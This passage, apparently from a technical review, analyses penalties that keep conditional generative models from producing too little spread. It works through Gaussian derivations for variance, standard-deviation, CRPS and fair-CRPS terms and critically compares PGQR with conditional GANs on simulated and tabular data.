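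This penalty discourages the generator from imitating randomness through rapid changes in $x$. It does not reward spread by itself, since a generator that returns a constant has zero gradient and incurs no penalty. The striped generator, by contrast, jumps by 4 units at every stripe boundary, so with stripes of width 0.01 its average gradient is about 400. Without such jumps, a generator that ignores its noise must give similar outputs across a neighbourhood of conditions, and a critic that varies smoothly can detect this by comparing them with the varied real outputs there.

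Zheng and colleagues trained generators on two-dimensional Gaussians arranged on a circle, using 120 angles with ten samples each, and evaluated them at three angles in gaps in the training data. The penalty reduced the distance to the true distribution from 0.045 to 0.031. Having ten samples per angle made this problem easier than one with a single output per condition. The penalty also helped with images of 49 chair models, where the training angles were 20 degrees apart. The average error in the viewing angle was about 1.7, compared with 2.5 for an ordinary conditional GAN. However, the chairs were slightly less varied, and Zheng and colleagues suggest adding a separate diversity term where variety matters.

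## Mathematical analysis of penalties on too little variance

Samples for the same condition can differ too much as well as too little, so a loss with a variance penalty must have its minimum at the right spread. The location of the minimum depends on how fast the error term and the spread term change as the samples move apart. A single condition with a Gaussian outcome is enough to compare the possible forms of the loss. Let the true distribution be $N(0,1)$ and let the generator produce $N(m,s^2)$, where $m$ and $s$ can take any values during training. The correct solution is $m=0$ and $s=1$. Some calculations use a true standard deviation of $\sigma_0$ instead of 1, to test whether a loss adapts to the outcome's spread. All calculations before the discussion of memorisation assume unlimited data.

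### Squared error with a variance reward

The expected squared error of one sample is $1+m^2+s^2$. Subtracting $w$ times the variance of the samples gives

$$1+m^2+(1-w)s^2.$$

The best mean is 0 for every $w$, but no $w$ makes $s=1$ the unique best spread. If $w$ is below 1, the loss is lowest at $s=0$, as it is without the reward. If $w=1$, the loss does not depend on $s$, so every spread is equally good. If $w$ is above 1, the loss falls without limit as $s$ grows.

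Averaging $P$ samples before computing the error only moves the threshold from 1 to $1/P$. Bendel and colleagues considered and rejected this combination, because a reward with weight $1/P$ cancels the pull towards collapse without adding a pull towards the true variance. Even the cancellation needs an unbiased variance estimate. Dividing the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean by $P$ instead of $P-1$ leaves a term $s^2/P^2$ in the loss, which for two samples is half of the original pull towards collapse.

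Cancellation can still help if another term determines the spread. Suppose a critic computes the exact Wasserstein distance, which is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,|1-s|$ when the means agree. At the cancelling weight, the total loss is lowest at $s=1$. A larger weight leaves a term $-\delta s^2$, and $s=1$ is then at best a local minimum, because the distance grows linearly in $s$ and the reward quadratically. The loss falls again once $s$ exceeds about $0.40/\delta$. With $\delta=0.1$, a generator whose standard deviation exceeds 4 would widen without limit.

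With a standard-deviation reward, squared error does have a definite optimum, since the loss $1+m^2+s^2-ws$ is lowest at $s=w/2$. But if the true standard deviation is $\sigma_0$, the loss becomes $\sigma_0^2+m^2+s^2-ws$, and the optimum is still $s=w/2$. A weight of 2 is therefore right only for conditions with $\sigma_0=1$. A logarithmic reward $w\log s$ has the same defect, with its optimum at $s=\sqrt{w/2}$. Both rewards fail because the true variance and the generator's variance add in the squared error, so the slope with respect to $s$ does not depend on $\sigma_0$.

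### Absolute error with a standard-deviation reward

With absolute error, the two variances no longer separate. The regulariser of Bendel and colleagues takes the absolute error of the mean $\bar y$ of $P\ge2$ samples and subtracts $\beta$ times an estimate of the samples' standard deviation. In the Gaussian example, $y-\bar y$ has mean $-m$ and variance $1+s^2/P$. Its expected absolute value is lowest at $m=0$, where it equals $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. The loss is then

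$$J(s)=\sqrt{\frac2\pi\Big(1+\frac{s^2}{P}\Big)}-\beta s,\qquad J'(s)=\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\frac{s/P}{\sqrt{1+s^2/P}}-\beta.$$

Setting $J'(1)=0$ gives the weight

$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi P(P+1)}},$$

which is about 0.326 for $P=2$ and 0.094 for $P=8$. The loss is convex in $m$ and $s$, so there is no other minimum. The same weight works for every $\sigma_0$: multiplying $\sigma_0$ and $s$ by the same factor multiplies both terms of the loss by that factor, so the optimum is always $s=\sigma_0$. One weight can therefore give a narrow distribution for one condition and a wide one for another, which squared error with the same reward cannot do.

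The weight has to be fairly accurate. With two samples, a weight 10% too high gives $s=1.16$, and one 10% too low gives $s=0.86$. If the weight is too high by a factor of $\sqrt{P+1}$ or more (1.73 for two samples), the loss has no minimum and the spread grows without limit. More samples make the loss flatter. Complete collapse raises it by 0.146 with $P=2$ but only by 0.046 with $P=8$. Bendel and colleagues also note this flattening, and found that $P=2$ tended to work best in practice.

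Their Proposition 3.1 extends the result to whole images. It assumes that the generator's conditional mean and covariance can be set freely, and that, given the measurements, the pixels of both the true image and the samples are independent Gaussians. Under these assumptions, the loss with the weight above is lowest when the mean and covariance are correct. Because the loss is a sum over pixels, the proof repeats the one-pixel calculation for each pixel.

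If the true pixels are Gaussian but correlated, the optimum still has the right mean and standard deviation at each pixel, but the loss is the same whatever the correlations between the generated pixels. The covariance in the proposition is correct because the proposition assumes independent pixels, which makes every off-diagonal entry zero.

Without Gaussian distributions, even the spread can be wrong. The reward is really the samples' mean absolute deviation from their own average, multiplied by a factor that turns it into an unbiased estimate of the standard deviation for Gaussian samples. For two samples $y_1$ and $y_2$, the whole regulariser is

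$$|y-\bar y|-0.289\,|y_1-y_2|.$$

The two-coloured shirts have peaks at $-2$ and $+2$ and a true standard deviation of 2.06. If the generator can only produce Gaussians, the regulariser is lowest at a standard deviation of 2.69, which is 31% too wide. This Gaussian has a loss of 1.44, lower than the true distribution's 1.46. Minimising the regulariser alone would therefore lead a generator away from the true distribution, even if it could reproduce both colours.

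An incorrect generator can also have a lower loss than the correct one when the truth is Gaussian, because the Gaussian assumption also covers the generator. For a true $N(0,1)$ and two samples, the correct generator has a loss of 0.651, while an equal mixture of two Gaussians at $-0.85$ and $+0.85$, each with standard deviation 0.5, has a loss of 0.648. A critic could easily outweigh this tiny difference, but it shows that the regulariser is not a proper scoring rule.

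Skewed outcomes also bias the generator's mean. With many samples, $\bar y$ is close to that mean, and absolute error is lowest when the mean equals the true median. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the median is 0.69. If more than half of the days with a given weather map are dry, the median rainfall for that map is zero.

Bendel and colleagues acknowledge that images may not satisfy the Gaussian assumption, and they use held-out images to adjust the weight automatically during training. This adjustment can correct the overall amount of spread, but not a bias toward the wrong distribution shape.

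### The spread term inside the CRPS

The CRPS already contains a reward for spread, half the mean distance between samples, and its error term uses individual samples instead of their mean. To see why the weight is one half, multiply the spread term by a factor $c$. In the Gaussian example with $m=0$, the expected loss is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1+s^2)}{\pi}}-c\,\frac{s}{\sqrt\pi}.$$

The derivative is zero when $s/\sqrt{1+s^2}=c/\sqrt2$, so the optimum is

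$$s^2=\frac{c^2}{2-c^2}.$$

At $c=1$, the usual half weight, this gives $s=1$. *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* (Ephrati and Woodfield, 2025) introduced such a factor to vary the spread of forecasts for a small chaotic model of the atmosphere. In the Gaussian example, $c=0.9$ gives a standard deviation of 0.83 and $c=1.1$ gives 1.24. For $c\ge\sqrt2$, the loss has no minimum. The CRPS is therefore about as sensitive to its weight as the standard-deviation reward, but its correct weight is known in advance and does not depend on the type of distribution.

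This holds because of how the expected score compares with its lowest possible value. Let $Y$ and $\tilde Y$ be independent outcomes from the true distribution and $Y'$ and $Y''$ independent samples from the generator. The generator's expected score exceeds that of the true distribution by

$$\mathbb{E}|Y'-Y|-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}|Y'-Y''|-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}|Y-\tilde Y|.$$

This is half the energy distance, which is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) restates the corresponding result for the energy score. With any other weight on the spread term, the difference is no longer a distance. For the shirts, the expected CRPS is 1.14 for the true distribution and 1.22 for the best single Gaussian, so the CRPS ranks them correctly.

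### Errors from small sets of samples

A training step can only estimate the expected distances from a few samples. The plain estimator treats the $M$ samples $y_1,\dots,y_M$ as if they were the entire predicted distribution:

$$\text{CRPS}=\frac1M\sum_{j}|y_j-y|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}|y_j-y_k|.$$

The double sum has $M^2$ terms, but $M$ of them are zero because they compare a sample with itself. The expected spread term is therefore $c=(M-1)/M$ times its correct value. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (Roberts, 2026) derives the expected score for Gaussian samples, which contains this factor, and notes that the plain estimator rewards overconfident forecasts.

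With two samples, $c=0.5$ and the formula for the optimum gives $s^2=0.25/1.75$, so the best generator has a standard deviation of 0.38. Its nominal 95% intervals cover only 54% of the outcomes. With ten samples, the standard deviation is 0.83 and the coverage is 89%. More training data do not help, because the error is in the loss. If the true distribution is a standard Gaussian and the generator only rescales it, the energy score has the same optimum in every dimension, because changing the dimension multiplies both terms of the loss by the same constant.

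The fair CRPS corrects this by dividing by the number of pairs that compare different samples:

$$\text{fCRPS}=\frac1M\sum_{j}|y_j-y|-\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}|y_j-y_k|.$$

If the samples are independent, its expected value is exactly that of the CRPS for unlimited samples, so the optimum is $s=1$ even with two samples. In that case the formula simplifies to

$$\tfrac12\big(|y_1-y|+|y_2-y|-|y_1-y_2|\big),$$

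which is the distance from the observation to the interval between the samples. It is zero whenever the observation lies between them. The plain estimator equals this distance plus a quarter of the interval's width, which explains its preference for narrow forecasts. With more samples, the fair CRPS is the average of this distance over all pairs.

The spread does not grow without limit, even though any sufficiently wide pair scores zero. Independent samples often fall on the same side of the observation, and when they do, a wider distribution places them further from it.

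The fair score does have a weakness. If one of two samples equals the observation exactly, the other can be anywhere without changing the score. The same is true for one sample out of $M$ when all the others equal the observation. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, describe this degeneracy and warn that the low-precision arithmetic common in training can make it more likely. They developed a weather model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and trained it on a mixture of the two scores, the almost fair CRPS:

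$$\begin{aligned}\text{afCRPS}&=\alpha\,\text{fCRPS}+(1-\alpha)\,\text{CRPS}\\&=\frac1M\sum_j|y_j-y|-\frac{1-\epsilon}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}|y_j-y_k|,\qquad \epsilon=\frac{1-\alpha}{M}.\end{aligned}$$

If all samples but one equal the observation and the last is at a distance $d$ from it, the loss is now $\epsilon d/M$ instead of zero, so training moves the last sample towards the observation. This loss also introduces a small bias towards narrow forecasts. The spread term again has the wrong factor, this time $c=1-\epsilon$, and the same formula gives the optimum. Lang and colleagues used $\alpha=0.95$, with four samples for their coarser model and two for the finer one.

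| Samples $M$ | Plain CRPS: best $s$ | Plain CRPS: coverage of 95% interval | Almost fair CRPS, $\alpha=0.95$: best $s$ | Almost fair CRPS: coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 54% | 0.95 | 94% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 78% | 0.98 | 94% |
| 10 | 0.83 | 89% | 0.99 | 95% |
| 50 | 0.96 | 94% | 1.00 | 95% |

The choice of estimator matters little when evaluating a finished forecast with many samples. *Sonny-ENS* (2026), a paper on a weather model with 51 samples per forecast, reports that switching from the fair to the plain CRPS changed its headline skill by at most 0.56 percentage points. In training, where two to four samples are common, the choice can determine whether the intervals are usable.

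A model trained with a nearly unbiased loss can still have the wrong spread. In *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026), a model trained on the almost fair CRPS with two samples was close to calibrated for most variables but still under-dispersed for rainfall and radar reflectivity.

The fair correction also depends on the samples being independent given the condition. This holds if the generator draws fresh noise for each sample and processes the samples separately, but not if a network adjusts each sample after comparing it with the others. With two samples, such a network could always place one far below the observation and the other far above, and the fair score would be zero.

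Roberts analyses a milder case, a linear correction that uses the average of the samples. The uncorrected forecasts are already reliable, with a fair score of 0.564. With three samples, the correction that minimises the expected fair score lowers it to 0.446 but raises the spread-skill ratio from 1 to 2.45. With ten samples, the score falls to 0.556 and the ratio rises to 1.24. In both cases the score improves while the forecast gets worse. Minimising the plain score in this example keeps the ratio at 1, but the corrected samples vary too little from one forecast to the next.

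### The force near collapse

Two losses with the same optimum can differ in how strongly they push a nearly collapsed generator towards it. The slope of the spread term with respect to $s$ measures the strength of this push. Each term in the table has weight 1 and lowers the loss.

| Spread term | In the Gaussian example | Slope | Slope at $s=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | $-s^2$ | $-2s$ | $-0.02$ |
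| Standard deviation | $-s$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| Half the mean distance between samples (CRPS) | $-s/\sqrt\pi$ | $-0.56$ | $-0.56$ |
| Logarithm of the distance between two samples | $-\log s$, plus a constant | $-1/s$ | $-100$ |

A variance term pushes each sample away from the mean in proportion to its distance from the mean, so it has almost no effect on nearly identical samples. The force from a standard-deviation term stays constant as the samples get closer together, while the force from the logarithmic term, which Wang and colleagues add to the quantile loss, grows. Practical versions of the logarithmic term add a small constant inside the logarithm, which makes the force large but finite when the spread is near zero.

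*Hamiltonian JEPA* (Zoabi, Ali and Wolf, 2026) reports evidence of this difference from a related problem. Its network predicts numerical representations of future video frames, and it collapses if it gives all frames the same representation. The paper compares penalties that pull the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each direction of the representation towards 1. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the slope of $(\sigma-1)^2$ approaches $-2$, while the slope of $(\sigma^2-1)^2$, which is $4\sigma(\sigma^2-1)$, approaches zero. In development runs with the second penalty, the representation collapsed within about 50 to 100 training steps. The spread here is between different inputs, so the result supports the calculation but does not test a conditional generator.

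These slopes hold near zero but not at zero. When all samples coincide, the standard deviation has no derivative, and computing its gradient directly divides zero by zero. Using $\sqrt{s^2+\eta}$ with a small $\eta$ avoids this, but the slope becomes $-s/\sqrt{s^2+\eta}$, which again approaches zero when $s$ is well below $\sqrt\eta$. Therefore, $\sqrt\eta$ should be much smaller than any spread that matters.

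The force must also exceed the opposing slope of the error term. With unlimited data, it does so near zero for the CRPS, because the error term's slope, $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,s/\sqrt{1+s^2}$, vanishes at $s=0$ while the force from the spread term is constant. The same is true of absolute error with the standard-deviation reward. A variance reward, however, cannot give absolute error a minimum at any positive spread. Depending on the weight, the loss either falls without limit as $s$ increases from zero, or has a local minimum at zero and falls without limit at larger spreads.

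Suppose there is only one training output per condition, and the generator produces $N(y_i,s^2)$ at the training condition $x_i$. The error term of the CRPS is then $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,s$, whose gradient no longer weakens as $s$ approaches zero. Subtracting the spread term leaves a loss of about $0.23s$, which is lowest at $s=0$. Absolute error with the standard-deviation reward and two samples gives $(0.564-0.326)s\approx0.24s$, which is also lowest at $s=0$. Proposition 3.1 therefore does not protect against memorisation, because its weight makes the generator reproduce the spread of the outcomes at each condition, which is zero in the training data.

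Only an additional penalty can change this. Adding each kind of spread term to the CRPS at a memorised condition, with weight $w$, gives:

- With a variance term, the loss is $0.23s-ws^2$. Collapse remains a local minimum for every $w$, and for large $s$ the loss falls without limit.
- With a standard-deviation term, the loss is $(0.23-w)s$. The generator collapses if $w$ is below 0.23, and its spread grows without limit if $w$ is above it.
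- With a logarithmic term, the loss is $0.23s-w\log s$. It has one minimum, at $s=w/0.23$.

Of the three terms, only the logarithmic one gives a finite, positive spread. This agrees with a proposition by Wang and colleagues that memorisation does not occur for some positive weight. However, the data no longer determine the size of the spread. With $w=0.1$, a memorising generator ends up with a standard deviation of 0.43, whatever the true value. If the network learns from the full distribution $N(0,1)$, the CRPS alone gives the correct value of 1, and the same penalty raises it to 1.34. The right weight depends on how far the network would otherwise memorise, so it can't be derived from a formula that assumes unlimited data and has to be chosen using held-out observations.

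### Errors that a single measure of spread cannot correct

A generator can produce the required variance with rare extreme samples. Suppose it returns grey for 99% of the shirts and otherwise a value of $-20.6$ or $+20.6$, far outside the range of real colours. Its variance is 4.25, the same as the true variance. The mean distance between two samples is harder to match this way: it is 0.41 for this generator and 2.28 for the true distribution. But many distributions also share the same mean distance, so the error term or a critic has to determine the shape. The CRPS determines the shape for a single number, because it measures distances to the observation as well as between samples.

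Most losses for maps and images score each point separately, so they ignore correlations between points, as the cell-by-cell CRPS does. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) demonstrated this with sine waves of fixed height and random position. At any single point, waves of every length have the same distribution of values, so the fair CRPS was the same for every predicted wavelength in 4,000 repetitions with eight samples each. Lang and colleagues then separated each wave into a smoothed version and finer detail, at three scales in total, and scored each scale separately. This loss was lowest at the correct wavelength.

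Missing correlations make the intervals for averages too narrow. For example, suppose the true values at two grid cells are standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.8. A generator with the right distribution at each cell but no correlation gets the best possible expected CRPS at both. The true standard deviation of the two cells' average is 0.95, but the generator's is 0.71, so its nominal 95% interval covers only 86% of the outcomes. Increasing the variance at each cell would correct the interval for the average but make the intervals for the individual cells too wide. The energy score of both cells together detects the missing correlation, but it rises by only about 3%, so a modest error elsewhere could hide the increase.

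The spread can also be right on average but wrong for every condition. Suppose calm and stormy days are equally common, with true standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5. Squared error with a standard-deviation reward of weight 2.24 gives a standard deviation of 1.12 on all days. The average variance of the samples then equals the average squared error of the predicted mean, so the spread-skill ratio is exactly 1. But the 95% intervals contain practically every outcome on calm days and 86% on stormy ones. Roberts warns of such offsetting errors between weather regimes. Adjusting a single weight until the overall ratio is 1 cannot remove them, because a higher weight widens the intervals on both calm and stormy days.

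## Experiments with simulated and tabular data

The right weight for a variance penalty depends on how much the network memorises, which cannot be judged from the loss alone. Simulations are good for measuring this because the experimenter knows the true conditional distribution and can compare samples with it at any condition. Tabular data, with a few columns of inputs and one number to predict, are the next simplest case. For both, most of the direct evidence on a penalty comes from penalised generative quantile regression (PGQR), which Wang and colleagues developed for single-number outputs.

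### Penalised generative quantile regression

The noise in PGQR is a quantile level $\tau$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the output $G(x,\tau)$ is the predicted quantile at that level. The training loss is the quantile loss $\rho_\tau$ averaged over levels, plus a penalty on pairs of outputs that lie close together:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\mathbb{E}_\tau\,\rho_\tau\big(y_i-G(x_i,\tau)\big)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau,\tau'}\log\big(|G(x_i,\tau)-G(x_i,\tau')|+1/\alpha\big)\Big].$$

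Here $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are independent levels for the same condition, $\lambda\ge0$ is the penalty weight, and $\alpha>0$ keeps the logarithm finite when the two outputs are equal.

The constant $\alpha$ affects how strongly the penalty pushes two outputs apart, especially when they are close. At a distance $v$ the force is $\lambda/(v+1/\alpha)$, which equals $\lambda\alpha$ when the outputs coincide. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 or 5. If $\alpha=1$, the force only halves as the distance grows from zero to one unit. For outcomes that vary by about one unit, the penalty is therefore closer to a reward on the mean distance between samples than to a pure logarithm, whose force grows without limit near zero. Because $1/\alpha$ has the same unit as the outcome, the same value of $\alpha$ also has a different effect when rainfall is measured in millimetres than when it is measured in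 metres.

Quantile estimates from a neural network can cross, for example when the estimated 90% quantile exceeds the estimated 95% quantile. PGQR prevents this with two sub-networks. One receives only $\tau$ and has only non-negative weights, so its outputs cannot fall as $\tau$ rises. The other receives $x$ and has unrestricted weights. A final part with non-negative weights maps the sum of their outputs to one number. This mapping must be nonlinear, because otherwise $\tau$ would shift the output by the same amount at every $x$, and all conditions would have the same spread.

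Trying many values of $\lambda$ would normally require training many networks. Wang and colleagues instead give the network $\lambda$ as an input alongside $x$. Each training step draws a value of $\lambda$ from a grid of 100 values, which runs from 0 to about 2.7 in most of their experiments, and uses it in the loss. After one training run, the network can produce samples for every $\lambda$ on the grid.

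For each pair in a held-out validation set, one then draws 1,000 samples and computes the PIT value, the share of samples that lie below the observation. One chooses the $\lambda$ whose PIT values are closest to uniform by the Cramér–von Mises criterion, an average squared gap between the sorted values and evenly spaced ones. In support of this rule, Wang and colleagues prove that two independent random variables have the same distribution exactly when such a PIT value is uniform. That result concerns one pair of distributions, but a validation set has one observation for each of many conditions. The pooled PIT values can be uniform even if the individual predictions are wrong, as Gneiting and colleagues demonstrated with their four forecasters.

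### How little the guarantee promises

Wang and colleagues state in Proposition 2.2 that, for some $\lambda>0$, the output of a generator that minimises the penalised loss differs from the observed output for at least one training pair. The proposition doesn't specify the weight $\lambda$ or the size of the difference, so a generator that memorised 1,999 of 2,000 pairs and differed only slightly on the last one would satisfy it.

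The penalty can end strict memorisation without widening the 95% interval. Suppose the network can produce any outputs it needs at a training condition $x_i$. Moving the output at level $\tau$ a distance $d$ away from $y_i$ raises the quantile loss by at least $d\min(\tau, 1-\tau)$ and lowers the penalty term by at most $2\lambda\alpha d$. The move can therefore reduce the total loss only if $\tau$ is within $2\lambda\alpha$ of 0 or 1. With $\lambda=0.01$ and $\alpha=1$, every quantile from 2% to 98% stays exactly on the training output, so the 95% interval at that condition still has zero width. The proposition holds because the most extreme levels move for any positive $\lambda$.

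### A linear example with 20 covariates

Wang and colleagues first tested the penalty on a problem that ordinary linear regression would solve. The condition consisted of 20 independent standard Gaussian covariates, and the outcome was a linear function of them, with coefficients evenly spaced from $-2$ to 2, plus $N(0,1)$ noise. They used 2,000 training pairs, 200 validation pairs and a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

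Without the penalty, the 1,000 samples at a new condition were nearly identical. The tuning rule selected a penalty weight of $\lambda=0.01$ (with $\alpha=1$), and at that weight the samples at three test conditions closely matched the true Gaussian density. On the validation set, the standard deviation was close to the true value of 1 and the coverage close to 95%. At $\lambda=2.5$ the samples were clearly too spread out. The penalty can therefore produce too much variance as easily as too little, and the good result in this example depended on choosing the weight well.

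A weight of 0.01 is far too small, by the calculation above, to keep a fully flexible network from reproducing its training outputs, so something else must have limited the memorisation. The shared training may explain it. The same network is also trained on values of $\lambda$ up to 250 times larger, and if its outputs change smoothly with $\lambda$, some of the spread learned at large values will carry over to small ones. Training a separate network with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.01 would test this. The reported value can only be approximate, since the stated grid of 100 evenly spaced values from 0 to 2.5 has steps of about 0.025.

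A smaller network is an alternative to a penalty. Without a penalty, a network with two hidden layers of 50 units still gave too little variance. One with a single hidden layer of five units did well at two of the three test conditions, but its samples varied much too little at the third. Reducing the network's size helped but did not solve the problem, although three test conditions are limited evidence.

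### Comparison with adversarial generators

The main baselines in the larger simulations are two conditional GANs. The generative conditional distribution sampler (GCDS), from *A Deep Generative Approach to Conditional Sampling*, uses a critic that estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between generated and real pairs. The Wasserstein generative conditional sampler (WGCS), from *Wasserstein Generative Learning of Conditional Distribution*, uses a Wasserstein critic with a gradient penalty. Neither loss includes a term for the spread of samples generated under the same condition.

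Wang and colleagues trained GCDS with one hidden layer of 25 units, as its developers did. To match the size of the networks in PGQR, they also trained a version with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, which they call deep-GCDS. Each simulation had 2,000 pairs, with 80% used for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They repeated each simulation 20 times.

In Simulation 1, the outcome is the covariate multiplied by $-1$, 0 or 1 with equal probability, plus noise, so its distribution can have three peaks. Simulation 2 has five covariates, and the first determines whether the noise is skewed right or left. Simulation 3 also has five covariates. The coefficient of the first is $-2$ or 2 at random, which gives two peaks that merge when this covariate is near zero. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, with their average width in brackets.

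| Method | Simulation 1 | Simulation 2 | Simulation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGQR, $\alpha=1$ | 95% (23.5) | 93% (8.1) | 92% (6.6) |
| PGQR, $\alpha=5$ | 95% (23.4) | 95% (8.8) | 96% (6.6) |
| GCDS | 68% (15.5) | 92% (8.6) | 84% (5.8) |
| deep-GCDS | 38% (7.4) | 42% (2.1) | 28% (2.0) |
| WGCS | 15% (4.9) | 80% (9.2) | 71% (8.1) |

In Simulation 3, the true 95% intervals have an average width of about 6.6. PGQR's intervals matched this, while those of deep-GCDS were less than a third as wide. The predicted means of deep-GCDS had a mean squared error of 6.1, compared with 0.3 for PGQR. This large error fits well with memorisation of the training data. A generator that has memorised its training data returns, in effect, a single random outcome at a new condition, so the mean squared error of its predicted mean should be close to the variance of the outcome at a given condition, which averages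 5 in this simulation.

WGCS failed differently in the same simulation. Its intervals were wider than the true ones but covered only 71% of the outcomes. Many of the intervals must therefore have been in the wrong place, which a variance penalty cannot correct.

The two versions of GCDS suggest that network size matters as much as the loss. In Simulation 2, the small version covered 92% of the outcomes, almost the same as PGQR. The large version, with the same loss but about two million weights and only 1,600 training pairs, covered 42%. The penalty is therefore most useful when the network is much larger than the data can support. Wang and colleagues prefer such networks because they can represent more complicated relationships. Methods that estimate a density directly had mixed results. One that expands the density in smooth basis functions and estimates the coefficients from nearest neighbours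 covered between 91% and 96% in all three simulations, though its intervals in Simulation 3 were 9.1 wide. Another, based on random forests, covered only 44% in Simulation 1 and 56% in Simulation 2.

It is hard to tell from the table how much the penalty contributed, because PGQR also differs from the GANs in its loss, monotone network and tuning, and the comparison does not include PGQR without its penalty. The descriptions of the simulations also contain slips. With the standard Gaussian covariate stated for Simulation 1, a correct 95% interval would be about 3 wide on average, not 23. This need not affect the ranking, since all methods received the same data, but it makes the experiment harder to repeat.

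In Simulation 5, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a correct 95% interval is 0.39 wide. PGQR's intervals were 0.42 wide with 93% coverage at $\alpha=1$, and 1.01 wide with 99% coverage at $\alpha=5$, which illustrates how the effect of $\alpha$ depends on the units of the data. In Simulation 4, which has a nonlinear mean and constant noise, PGQR's intervals had 95% coverage, while those from the three GANs had between 76% and 87%.

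In Simulation 6, the noise variance grows exponentially with the combined size of the covariates. PGQR covered only 79% of the outcomes, about the same as the small GCDS at 80%, and its samples were much too narrow where the true variance was largest. The rule for choosing $\lambda$ does not prevent this, because it uses the pooled PIT values to pick one value for all conditions.

### Four real datasets

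Wang and colleagues also compared the four generators on real data. "Machine" contains the excitation current of electric motors, "fish" contains the concentration at which chemicals kill minnows, "noise" contains the sound pressure from aircraft wing sections, and "YVRprecip" contains the daily precipitation at Vancouver's airport. They again split each dataset at random into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Each entry gives the coverage, with the average width in brackets.

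| Dataset | Observations | PGQR | GCDS | deep-GCDS | WGCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| machine | 557 | 96% (2.8) | 91% (1.9) | 87% (1.5) | 69% (1.7) |
| fish | 908 | 96% (3.3) | 79% (2.4) | 54% (1.1) | 80% (2.4) |
| noise | 1,503 | 92% (7.6) | 0% (1.7) | 0% (0.2) | 0% (22.4) |
| YVRprecip | 10,958 | 94% (12.6) | 73% (3.6) | 89% (16.1) | 6% (2.5) |

PGQR has the best coverage in every row, and Wang and colleagues suggest that vanishing variability made the other methods' intervals too narrow. This cannot be the explanation for "noise", where WGCS's intervals were three times as wide as PGQR's but were in the wrong place and contained none of about 150 test observations.

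The same is true of the narrower intervals in that row. If the errors are roughly Gaussian and PGQR has their scale about right, correctly centred intervals 1.7 wide would cover about 30% of the outcomes, and intervals 0.2 wide would cover about 4%. Zero coverage for all three GANs, the most striking result in the table, suggests failed training or a problem with the scale of the outcome, and has little to do with variance.

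The precipitation data are ambiguous in another way. Deep-GCDS produced wider intervals than PGQR, but its intervals covered fewer days. Many daily totals are exactly zero, and an interval whose lower end is slightly above zero misses every dry day, however wide it is. Small errors at the lower end can therefore greatly reduce coverage.

On the remaining two datasets, "machine" and "fish", the rivals' intervals were both narrower and less reliable than PGQR's, as under-dispersion would predict. It is unclear how much of PGQR's advantage here comes from its tuning. Its penalty weight was chosen to make the PIT values on held-out data as uniform as possible, which is nearly the same as choosing it for good coverage, and the GANs had no comparable adjustment.

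The simplest way to calibrate the intervals would be to multiply their widths by a common factor chosen on the validation data. With roughly Gaussian errors, GCDS would need a factor of about 1.16 to reach 95% coverage on "machine". Its intervals would then be 2.2 wide, against 2.7 for PGQR at the same coverage. On "fish", the factor would be 1.56, and the widths would be 3.7 for GCDS and 3.1 for PGQR. Errors with heavier tails would require larger factors. The test sets are also small. On "machine", the difference between 96% and 91% coverage is three motors. So on these two datasets, the tuning alone could account for most of the difference in coverage, and neither method has clearly narrower intervals once both are calibrated.

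Simulation 3 provides better evidence that the advantage can go beyond calibration. The means predicted by deep-GCDS had a squared error of 6.1, in addition to the outcome's own variance of 5. Rescaling an interval can correct its width but not an error in its centre. Intervals of constant width around those means would have to be about 13 wide to cover 95% of the outcomes, twice the width that PGQR needed.

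Wang and colleagues also used data on 1,466 older adults to predict the ratio of lean to fat tissue in the limbs from body weight. Here the shape of the distribution is more interesting than its width. The samples had one peak for people weighing 45.4 kg and two for those weighing 77.5 kg, probably because men and women of that weight differ in this ratio and the network did not have sex as an input. An estimate of the average would have fallen between the two peaks.

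### Collapse towards the overall mean

In *Generative Conditional Distributions by Neural (Entropic) Optimal Transport*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) give independent evidence that conditional GANs can fail on tabular data. One of their datasets contains the 1978 earnings of 16,177 people and attributes such as age, education and earlier earnings. More than 13,000 combinations of attributes occur only once, but the most common one occurs 47 times. They held out the 0.1% of combinations with the most people and trained on the rest. For each held-out combination, they could compare a generator's samples with the real earnings of a whole group of people, which is rarely possible outside simulations.

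The competing model was a conditional Wasserstein GAN from the economics literature. Its samples clustered around the average earnings in the training set, whichever attributes it received. The average Wasserstein distance between its samples and the real outcomes was about 13,400 dollars. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions, was 0.88. This statistic would be about 0.5 if every sample equalled the true median, so the GAN's samples were centred on the wrong value as well as too similar. On simulated oesophageal cancer data, where the outcome is a patient's remaining quality-adjusted life years, the statistic was 0.94.

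The GAN ignored both the condition and the noise, which Nguyen and colleagues call mode collapse. This differs from the memorisation seen in deep-GCDS, in which a network follows the individual training outputs too closely. Nguyen and colleagues describe a parameter search for their own method but not for the GAN, so better settings might have avoided part of the failure.

Their loss has two terms, neither of which rewards spread. The first compares the outputs that the generator produces from uniform noise with an estimate of the cumulative distribution at each training condition. The second penalises differences between the distributions generated at neighbouring conditions, measured by entropic optimal transport, a smoothed version of the Wasserstein distance that is easier to compute. This penalty lets the generator learn from people with similar attributes the outcomes that a single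 person's record lacks.

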